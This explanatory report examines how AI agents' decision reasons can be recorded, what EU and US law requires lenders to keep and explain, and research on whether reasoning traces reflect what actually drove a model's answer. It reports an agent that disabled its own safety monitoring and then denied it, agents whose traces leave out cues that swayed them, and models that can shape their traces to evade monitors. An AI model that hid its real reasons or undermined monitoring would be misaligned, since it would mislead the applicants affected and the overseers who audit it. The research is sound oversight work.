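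In one example, an agent at the software company Oracle investigates why users cannot connect to a database. It checks the listener, the program that accepts connections. It might be checking every layer of the system in order, or it might have spotted a clue in the error message. The action log would be the same in both cases.

In the loan case, the most interesting step is the search of the internal notes at 10:02:23. If the agent had recorded the observation "arrears are high in this area, so apply the cap strictly", the lender would have evidence that the final sentence left something out. The observation would still be the agent's own account, but written while it was working on the application, before it composed a reason for the applicant. Courts value officials' working notes for a similar reason.

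Before each command, one experimental coding agent must write a reason and label the command as one of seven types, such as collecting information, changing something or testing a hypothesis. If either the reason or the type is missing, the software does not run the command. When the agent tests a hypothesis, it must also state what it believes and what would refute that belief.

In one run, the agent was fixing a script that summarised customer orders. It wrote that there should be four unique customers and listed their names. The instructions asked for the number of different customers across all orders, which was seven. The run ended one call later, and the final check failed because it got four instead of seven. A supervisor reading the agent's reasons could have spotted the mistake before the final check, but the commands alone didn't show it.

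The mistaken belief was in the free text, and no list of types would have captured it. Typed fields have other uses. If the agent labels a command as collecting information but the command would delete a file, software can refuse to run it. Vispute and Kadam also want to compare thousands of investigations, for example to see how often human experts disagree with the agent when its stated confidence is below 0.7. This is difficult with free text because models word the same reason in different ways.

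If the lender had to choose between fields and free text, free text would be better. A second model can sort sentences into categories later, with some errors, but nobody can recover a detail the agent never wrote down. The Canadian officer's notes about Mavis Baker revealed his attitude because he wrote them in his own words, and a form with tick boxes would probably have hidden it. In practice the lender can have both, using fields for whatever it needs to compare, such as the ratio, the rule and the exceptions considered, and leaving room for a few sentences.

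The lender also has to choose when to ask the agent for its reason. If the agent gives its reason before it acts, a supervisor can still stop it, and the agent cannot adjust the reason to suit the result. Vispute and Kadam add that an intent may be impossible to reconstruct later because the model never stated it. But asking first makes the agent generate extra text at every step and may change what it does. The reason may still not be honest, as Vispute and Kadam acknowledge, because the agent may rationalise as it goes along or fill the fields with plausible but meaningless text.

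Some information, including the result of an action and what the agent concluded from it, is only available after the action. The agent's intent should therefore be recorded before each step and its observation after it, as separate entries that the agent cannot edit.

Software can check part of what the agent reports against an independent log of its tool calls. This exposes errors like one in the system that Vispute and Kadam run, where an agent reported searching a data region in Montreal but its request named Ashburn. The same check could show that the lender's agent never opened a document it claimed to have read.

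### Options the agent rejected

Cranefield and Oren propose recording the options an agent considered, the one it chose, its justifications, the relevant facts at each decision point and the results. International guidance from 2026 also advises developers to log rejected plans.

Cranefield and Oren's hypothetical earthquake scenario shows why recording reasons is worthwhile. A robot delivers supplies hours late after running into an obstacle that was not on its map. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow a survey only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The robot had followed its instructions, so the operator changes the threshold to one hour. A record of the chosen route alone would not have led the operator to that rule.

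For A-1047, a list of rejected options would show whether the agent had considered a smaller loan. This would be weaker evidence than the robot's answer, which came from a fixed rule, because a language model might list the smaller loan just to fill in the alternatives on the form.

Deciding how much to keep is also hard. Cranefield and Oren note that the agent and the people who question it may disagree about what is relevant, and that a full record may expose information about others. They doubt that any answer can be proved correct and suggest that organisations set their own rules.

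### What would have changed the decision

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. Lumbroso's format has five parts: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the level of confidence and a *falsifier*, which is the evidence or change that would cause someone to revise the recommendation. If a record contains no such condition and a reader can't work one out, the decision may have been an approval that would have been given whatever the facts were.

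One of Lumbroso's examples is a record of the choice of a login system for a mobile app. The recommended system lets a user's access continue for a short time after the company cancels it. According to the record, another system would be the better choice if a security review required cancellation to take effect at the next request. A reader can check whether a review has required this without knowing what the record's author was thinking.

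For the loan, the agent could record what it would have decided if the facts had been different. It could state that it would have approved the application if the ratio had been 40% or less, which tells the applicant what to change, and that it would have made the same decision without the postcode note. The sentence about the ratio implies the first statement but not the second. Recording the second commits the lender to a specific claim about the note that somebody can try to disprove.

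People and agents do not find such conditions easy to write. Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from everyday use of the format, and all ten described the consequences of being wrong. A typical example would be "if this is wrong, we lose a week moving everyone to another login system". That may be true, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether the choice was wrong. The sample is tiny and comes from Lumbroso's own work, so it shows only that the mistake is easy to make, even for the person who designed the format.

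A condition can also be false. Lumbroso proposes testing it by changing the facts and rerunning the model, but has not yet done so.

A record-keeping rule also has to specify which decisions need a reason. Lumbroso discusses Virginia, where a risk score identifies some nonviolent offenders as suitable for an alternative to prison. Judges there have to explain a sentence in writing only if it falls outside the state's guidelines. For these offenders, the guidelines allow both the alternative and the usual sentence, so a judge can follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a written reason. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same risk score. The pattern appeared only in the combined figures, and the rules had not required judges to record the reasons that might have explained individual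 sentences. Lumbroso does not claim that written reasons would have reduced the gap.

The lender would make a similar mistake if it recorded reasons only for refusals. An investigator also needs the agent's reasons for approving loans above the cap to find out whether it treats a ratio of 43% more leniently in other postcodes.

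## What must be recorded about automated decisions today?

Nobody has to use any of these formats. Where the lender does business determines what it must record and what it must tell the applicant. The European Union has the newest rules and the most complicated timetable.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest duties to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists many high-risk uses. Leaseurope reminds leasing firms in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk. Some duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system, and others on the *deployer*, which uses it. The lender is the deployer, and also the provider if it built the agent itself.

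The logging rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially;
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

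None of the three purposes is to answer a borrower who was refused a loan. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) checked the provisions behind each purpose and found that they all concern the system as a whole. A log could serve all three purposes without showing which document or model call determined a loan decision.

Article 12 sets a minimum for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring. The lender's agent must keep a log, but the Article does not specifically require that log to include the search of the internal notes or the agent's reason for searching.

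The Act leaves the missing detail to a technical standard, which the European Commission requested from the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec in 2025. But as Mahale points out, the request on logging contains no list of its own and only refers back to the Act, requiring the standard to cover everything in Article 12. The standards bodies may still go further than the request requires. A draft on logging was out for comment until August 2026, but such drafts are not public.

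Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers in paragraph 6. Both duties cover only the logs under the organisation's control, so if the agent calls an outside service, the full record may be split between companies. Banks and other regulated financial firms keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer. Providers must also keep the technical documentation, which includes a description of how the system's components fit together, for ten years. It could show that the agent can search internal notes, but not that it found one about A-1047's postcode.

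### A right to an explanation before a duty to keep logs

The Act also gives the applicant a right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand one from a deployer that based a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

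This right and the logging duty were both due to start on 2 August 2026, but Mahale noticed that only the right did. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. The amendment left Article 86, which is in a later chapter, on the original timetable. The dates in the Regulation confirm Mahale's account. For sixteen months, people can ask for an explanation before the Act obliges anyone to keep the logs that might support it.

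Deployers' duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them has been postponed, like the logging duties, to December 2027. Until then, under the AI Act alone, the applicant may not know that she has anything to ask about. A regulator's right to demand the logs was also postponed to that date.

The duty to investigate serious incidents did not move. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against the lender's borrowers could qualify. The provider would then have to investigate, and would have to inform the authorities before altering the agent in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. Mahale observes that this is the closest the Act comes to requiring an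 inquiry into what caused an output, and that it doesn't specify any record for the investigator to work from.

The right to an explanation may be weaker than its start date suggests, for reasons Mahale does not discuss. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules classifying systems as high-risk are among those that moved to December 2027. A lender could therefore argue that no credit system is legally high-risk before then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit.

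The lender has a better argument under another amendment. The European Union changed Article 111 so that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. Because the wording covers "this Regulation", not just the postponed sections, a literal reading could exempt an agent that the lender started using in 2026 from Article 86 altogether. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital explaining the change refers to sparing existing systems extra requirements and certification, but not to people's right to an explanation.

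Even where Article 86 applies, Mahale doubts that it requires much explanation of how the system produced its output. The article covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and neither phrase clearly includes that process. This makes sense when a loan officer reads a score and then decides, because she can explain her decision without explaining the score. It makes less sense for A-1047, where the output is the decision. The lender could write that an AI agent handled the application and refused it because of the 43% ratio. If the refusal actually depended on the postcode note, the applicant could fairly say that she had not been given the main element. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, takes the broader view that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

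Article 86 also gives way where other EU law already provides the same right. For a loan refused entirely by software, it often does.

### The Court of Justice on automated credit checks

According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 entered the AI Act with little discussion, although lawyers had long argued over whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already contained a right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them.

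The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result, and the dispute went through the Austrian authorities and courts.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not understand either well enough to contest the decision. The Court suggested that an agency might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the outcome.

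If the agency believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

For A-1047, this is a more demanding standard than Article 86. The lender could say that it would have approved the loan at a ratio of 40% or less, which is the kind of answer the Court had in mind. But the applicant's postcode is also personal data. If a different postcode would have changed the outcome, an explanation that mentions only the ratio leaves out a principle the agent applied. The Court was considering a conventional credit assessment, where the agency could look up how its own calculation worked, but the lender has no such calculation to consult.

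The GDPR requires the lender to be able to demonstrate compliance, which would be difficult without some record of how the agent reached the refusal. It doesn't prescribe what a log must contain, but it forbids the lender to keep personal data for longer than necessary, so the lender can't store every trace forever.

This right to an explanation of the logic mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated means. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee forward whatever the software recommends. If the employee actually reconsiders each application, Article 86 becomes more important, since it covers decisions that a person bases on an AI system's output. A 2023 EU directive on consumer credit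 overlaps with both rules by entitling borrowers to an explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing. National laws were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, partly to make it harder for lenders to hide discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them.

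The lender must give the *principal* reasons. Under the regulation, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The agent's sentence about the 43% ratio is already more detailed than the sample form, which lists "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason.

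But if the postcode note was a principal reason, the sentence breaks the rule however detailed it is. Under the commentary on scoring systems, lenders must disclose every principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The regulation requires a scoring system to have a statistical basis, so an agent that reads a policy as text probably isn't one. It would then fall under the rules for *judgmental* systems, which require the reasons to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. That phrase was written with a loan officer in mind, but the duty to give the principal reasons applies to both kinds of system.

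The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that a model's complexity does not excuse a vague or missing reason. It also warned that lenders who use software to estimate a model's reasons afterward must be able to check that the estimates are accurate, which may be impossible with some models. In 2023 it added that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the sample form if that item doesn't reflect the actual reason.

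Circulars are guidance, and the bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. Even without the two circulars, the Act and Regulation B would require lenders to give specific, principal reasons.

In the United States, Regulation B also requires lenders to keep records. For consumer loans, they must keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months. However, the word "used" leaves room for dispute. A lender that insists the postcode note played no part in the refusal could also claim that it never used the note, and so did not have to keep it.

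### What platforms write when they must give reasons

Some of the best evidence of how companies respond to a duty like this comes from online platforms. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to *hosting services*, which store content for their users. If a service removes a post or suspends an account, for instance, it must send the user a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. As Brandes sets out, the statement must cover:

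- the restriction, and where relevant its duration and the countries it covers;
- the facts the decision relied on;
- whether the service used automated means;
- the law or contract term behind the decision, and why the content falls under it;
- how the user can challenge it.

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026. The lender has no such duty, because refusing a loan is not a restriction on hosted content, and no comparable collection of loan refusals exists. But anyone can use the Commission's database to see what companies write when the law requires a reason for every decision.

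Brandes compared the database's 35 fields with the ten questions a decision record should answer. The fields can fully answer four: what material the decision relied on, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. They can partly answer what someone originally claimed about the content and what the decision does not establish. They cover some of the latter because a platform can tick a box to show that it doesn't consider the content illegal. There are no fields for why the matter was unsettled, what must stay true for the restriction to hold, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it.

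Article 17 requires platforms to tell users how they can challenge a decision, but the public database has no field for this information. Its absence from the database is therefore not necessarily a failure by the platforms. A researcher who sees only the database may underestimate what the user received.

Brandes read 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Pinterest and Airbnb, to see what platforms actually write in these fields. All 25 made clear who had decided and what the restriction was. But 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the database has a field for that explanation. Of these, 15 repeated the rule or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three cited a narrower rule without identifying what in the item had broken it.

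In the best explanation, a platform said it had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions that the extension did not use, and it named both. The developer could check that claim and fix the problem. At the other extreme, one platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". In another statement, the team admitted that the content date was false. They had not known the real date, so they had copied the date of the decision so that they could upload the form.

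The count of 18 depends on how strictly one reads the statements. For example, a platform rejected one photograph for a "Photo Quality Issue". Under the coding rule as first written, that counts as an explanation because it identifies something about the photograph. Under a stricter reading, it does not count because the same phrase would fit any poor photograph. The stricter reading was adopted after 13 statements had been read but before any grades were recorded. On that reading, 24 of the 25 statements lacked an explanation, and the only exception was the browser extension.

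Neither figure is an estimate for the whole database. Brandes put 396 platforms in random order and took the first statement shown for 2 November 2026 from each in turn, until there were 25. Two statements came from later in the month because of database errors. Small marketplaces therefore counted as much as services that file millions of statements. A language model assigned the grades, a second model reviewed them and Brandes checked the result, but no independent person repeated the coding. Users may also have received better explanations than those in the public statements. Still, Brandes had expected most statements to explain how the rule applied, and the sample contradicts this on either reading.

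The table shows what each law would require for A-1047. For the American row, we assume that she applied to a lender in the United States.

| Law | What the lender must keep | What it must tell the applicant | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs for at least six months, with no minimum content for credit; regulated financial firms keep them under financial services law | That a high-risk AI system is involved | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
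| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing specified | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | In force since 2 August 2026, but may not cover systems already in use |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No set log, but enough to demonstrate compliance | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, on request | In force |
| EU consumer credit directive | Depends on national law | An explanation of the automated assessment, on request | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
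| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The application, the information used and the reasons, for 25 months | The specific, principal reasons, with the refusal or on request | In force in the United States |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Nothing about a loan | Nothing about a loan | In force for hosting services |

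## Does an AI agent's stated reasoning match what moved it?

Several of these laws, including Regulation B and the GDPR, depend on the actual reason for the decision on an application. For A-1047, the lender's main evidence of that reason is text the agent generated. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test how accurately such text reflects the actual reason.

### Four records of one decision

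When people say that a log contains an agent's reasoning, they may mean any of four things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by how close they are to the model's computation.

| Record | What it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the network as it works | Nobody can read a reason straight from them |
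| Raw reasoning trace | The text the model generates before its answer | It may omit something that influenced the answer, or contain an argument that had no influence |
| Provider's summary | A shortened or filtered version of the trace | It may drop doubts, backtracking and corrections, add unsupported claims, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was |
| Explanation for the user | The account in a letter, report or chat window | It may serve clarity, company policy or persuasion at the expense of accuracy |

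Suppose the raw trace for A-1047 read, "Arrears are high round here. Slightly over the cap. Offer less? No, refuse." The provider's summary might be "Assessed affordability and local risk, then refused", and the letter gives only the ratio. The summary leaves out the option of a smaller loan, and the letter also leaves out the postcode. Li and colleagues warn of these later losses but did not measure them, because they studied only activations and raw traces.

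The lender may never see the raw trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to open raw traces to qualified outsiders, but accept that there are reasons not to publish them. Competitors could train models on the traces, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Raw traces can also be hard to read. When OpenAI recently published extracts from some agents' traces, it put "plain-language interpretations" beside them, which adds another layer between the reader and the computation.

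An agent's later explanation can be wrong even about its actions. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that an agent had weakened its internal safety monitoring and then denied it. An action log can expose a false denial but not a false reason, so most of the research concerns the first step in the table, from the activations to the raw trace.

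Davies and Bearman describe three ways that step can go wrong. No single test catches all three. The model may settle on an answer and then generate a justification for it. Researchers look for this by planting a cue and checking whether the trace mentions it. The model may also need to generate text to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation that the text makes possible. Researchers look for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance drops as expected. Finally, the model may hide information in its choice of words, which is called *steganography*. Researchers look for this by paraphrasing the reasoning to see whether the exact wording mattered.

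### Planting a hint

The cue test is the best known, and its basic form has four steps:

1. Ask a model a question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer in the hint.
4. Count how many of those reasoning traces mention the hint.

Li and colleagues ran a version of this with 398 multiple-choice questions. On one about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model DeepSeek-14B correctly chose the answer about pilgrimages. When the prompt added that a Stanford professor endorsed the answer about rebuilding trade routes, the model chose that instead. Presenting the same wrong answer as the user's own belief didn't change its choice, so the professor's authority seems to have made the difference. If a trace gives reasons for choosing trade routes but never mentions the professor, it leaves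 out something that changed the answer. The auditors of A-1047 don't have this kind of comparison, because nobody planted the postcode note and tested the agent without it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test for reasoning traces in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they ordered the answer choices in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) for the next question too, and generated plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for instance by cutting it short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model probably did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues recount in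 *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) that the results of these tests suggested larger models could be less faithful.

Those models did not have the long reasoning traces that later became standard. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two models that did, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Li and colleagues found a mention of the professor in 73% of a small, selected set of traces. The figures are not comparable because the models, hints and selection differ, and there is no reason to expect one rate of faithfulness for all models and questions.

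Checking for a mention is also a weak test, because the trace could mention the professor once and then give arguments for trade routes as if the choice rested on merit alone. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether the trace records a decision to tailor the answer to the cue. The cues reveal a user's preference, such as a liberal or conservative leaning, and one scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers ran 5,000 prompts with cues and 100 without on 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters.

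They report two rates. The first is the share of cue-following answers whose trace records the decision to tailor, which they call *verbalized commitment*. The second is the share of all cued answers that follow the cue without such a record, or *unverbalized adoption*:

unverbalized adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalized commitment)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and 30 of those traces record the decision to follow it, verbalized commitment is 0.6 (30 of 50) and unverbalized adoption is 0.2 (20 of 100). Unverbalized adoption matters because a model that rarely follows cues can only rarely follow them without recording it, even if its traces never mention the decision.

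The study also varied where the cue came from, which makes it useful for the loan case. The same text appeared in the user's message in some prompts and was returned by a tool in others, as the search tool returned the postcode note. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. Verbalized commitment was lower by between 0.08 (GLM 5.2) and 0.77 (OLMo 3.1-32B), and unverbalized adoption was higher by between 0.03 and 0.21. Models were also less open about preferences they had to infer from raw material, such as a chain of emails, than about those a summary stated outright.

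A lender could tell the agent to attribute every relevant fact to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. When Gema and colleagues tested this instruction, the gap between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message, which the lender would not want. The instruction did reduce unrecorded use of tool results in GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made only small differences and did not reliably close the gap.

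These rates may not carry over to lending, because the postcode note is information about risk, not a preference the agent might want to satisfy. Gema and colleagues also wrote the tool call into the transcript themselves instead of letting the model choose to make it. A second AI judge gave higher rates of verbalized commitment for every model, though it reproduced the main pattern. Still, the lender's agent received the note by the route on which all 15 models disclosed the least.

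Outsiders depend mostly on developers' own tests of the leading closed models. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, although less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative but harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

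OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model is also much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning trace contains. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Nobody is likely to tell a lending agent to hide its reasons, so the omissions that Gema and colleagues found without any such instruction are more relevant to lending agents.

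### Reasoning after the answer

A trace may mention everything relevant and still mislead if the model settled on its answer before it began the argument. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settled on their answers. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's activations. They also forced the models to answer early, and had another model read the trace so far.

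On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the reader could. The models were already confident but kept generating text that didn't show it. On hard, multi-step science questions, more of the reasoning was genuine. Sudden changes of direction and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large shift, so they seem genuine. Stopping the model once the probe was confident removed up to 80% of the text on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

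A model's written reasoning and its internal state can point to different answers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question for which Llama 3.1 8B's activations favoured the correct option, 1.58 m/s, with a probability of at least 0.89 throughout 15 steps. But the model wrote out a calculation that gave 0.5 m/s, and then wrote that this matched none of the choices. The measurement may show only which option the model favoured, not whether it could solve the problem. Even so, anyone who kept the calculation as a record of the model's reasoning would have recorded 0.5 m/s rather than the answer its activations favoured.

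Developers may be able to train models to do less reasoning after they have committed to an answer. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a probe to detect this and withheld reward during training from responses with a lot of it. This reduced such reasoning by 11–100% across four kinds of task, without hurting accuracy. Simply rewarding shorter responses made the problem worse.

Du and colleagues asked a related question: can a reader tell which steps of a trace mattered? To measure a step's real importance, they cut the trace off just before it and had the model finish from there 50 times, then did the same from just after it. The step's *advantage* is the change in the share of runs that reach the original answer. If s is the text so far and a is the step, then

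A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the probability of reaching that answer from s, and Q is the probability once the model has added a. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for an error in its setup. The two sentences look equally important. The first changed nothing, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

A step counted as *consequential* if it very probably changed the figure by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test set, only about 2% of steps qualified. AI judges that read the text were poor at finding these steps, and the best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Specially trained judges reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right. The traces came from small models doing mathematics, so the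 results for a lending agent could be quite different.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of a hint by giving a small model 100 moral disputes, with and without a cue suggesting that the person who described the dispute was not in the wrong. At least one reasoning step affected the answer in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. In the other 85%, nothing in the reasoning affected the answer, including any sentence that mentioned the cue. A trace that discusses the postcode note might therefore only comment on a decision the model had already made.

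A step can be true and logically necessary to the argument and still have no advantage. If a model is good enough at a problem to reach the right answer from any point, no single step raises its chances. For A-1047, the calculation at 10:02:31 could be a correct and complete basis for refusing and still have changed nothing, because the agent would have refused anyway.

### A faithful trace can still mislead its reader

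With thousands of traces to check, the lender would probably use another model. Its success would depend on *monitorability*, which Li and colleagues define as whether a particular monitor can detect a particular property better than a simple baseline. They argue that monitorability and faithfulness need separate evidence, and use two studies to show why.

In the first study, DeepSeek-14B analysed computer code for security flaws. The researchers found some evidence that its stated reasoning was connected to its answers. When they suppressed a pattern of activations linked to identifying a flaw, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer.

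The jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time. A program that labelled every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. The jury was far too generous. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, it unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's claim that certain characters in the input would make a program write past the end of its memory. This is impossible because all the functions involved stop at the same character. On the easier question of whether an analysis was fully correct, the jury scored slightly above the baseline, but the difference could have been due to chance. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was feasible.

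The jury was poor at reading the traces, so its failure does not show whether they were faithful. Li and colleagues accept that newer models may do better, but a better jury would not make the traces more faithful.

In the second study, the one with the Stanford professor, the monitor correctly sorted all 22 cases into those where the cue had changed the answer and those where it had not. But it had the correct answers, and a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the network that controlled the effect all failed. The monitor's success shows that one can detect the influence of authority in such cases, but not whether the traces describe it truthfully.

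Gema and colleagues measured how much a trace helps a monitor. They had GPT-5.6-Luna score each answer for signs of tailoring. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, it scored the tailored one higher about 71–73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the trace helped slightly when the cue was in the user's message, but had no detectable benefit when a tool had returned the cue. The trace helped a weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, in both cases, though that monitor was less accurate overall.

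If a vendor tells the lender that its monitor checked every trace and found no sign of postcode bias, the lender should ask how often the monitor detects such bias when someone has planted it in a tool's results. Li and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim list every link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed.

### When the model needs the text

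*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes a good case for more optimism. It distinguishes reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A hint such as "the professor thinks it's C" takes no working out, so the model can use it without writing anything down. If the hint were a long sum whose result gave the letter, the model would probably have to do the sum visibly in its trace. On this view, the results of the hint experiments are so discouraging partly because the hints are easy to use.

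The evidence on question difficulty fits this view. Boppana and colleagues found more genuine reasoning on hard questions. Du and colleagues found that responses to hard competition problems almost always contained a consequential step, while many responses to easier problems had none.

When a log shows that an agent needed many steps to reach a figure, those steps are more likely to be the ones it used, which is reassuring for some of what agents do. An agent trying to move money through several accounts without triggering an alert would have to plan, and the plan would probably leave traces in its text. Honest but complicated work, such as reconciling six months of bank statements from an applicant with three irregular jobs, would probably leave traces too.

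The postcode note, "Arrears are high in this area", is easy to act on. It is one short sentence that points towards one of two outcomes, so it is much more like the professor's opinion than a long sum. Comparing 43% with 40% is also easy. Most of the decisions that companies want to hand over in bulk, including small loans, refunds and content removals, are routine, and the people affected by them are among the most likely to ask for reasons. The condition for faithful reasoning is therefore least likely to hold in the ordinary cases that ombudsmen see most.

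Models may also need a reasoning trace less often as they improve. OpenAI reported that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without one "is greatly expanded", according to Davies and Bearman. A trace that was necessary for last year's model may be optional for its replacement, and the lender could not detect the change from the log.

A model can depend on generating text without depending on what the text says. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) separates reasoning that improves an action from reasoning that reflects how the model chose it. The paper compares a driving model on 200 scenes before and after further training that rewarded it for driving more like an expert. After this training, the model often predicted better routes even where its stated reasoning was no better, or worse.

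Foutter and colleagues give an example of a faithful reason: a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road. Without the tree, the car should drive straight on. They trained a critic to check that the description matches the scene, that each step follows from the last and that the manoeuvre fits the stated reason. A faithful trace must pass all these checks, but an unfaithful one can pass them too, because the model may have chosen the manoeuvre without relying on the text. The agent's sentence about A-1047 would pass similar checks.

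### What an after-the-fact rationale is evidence of
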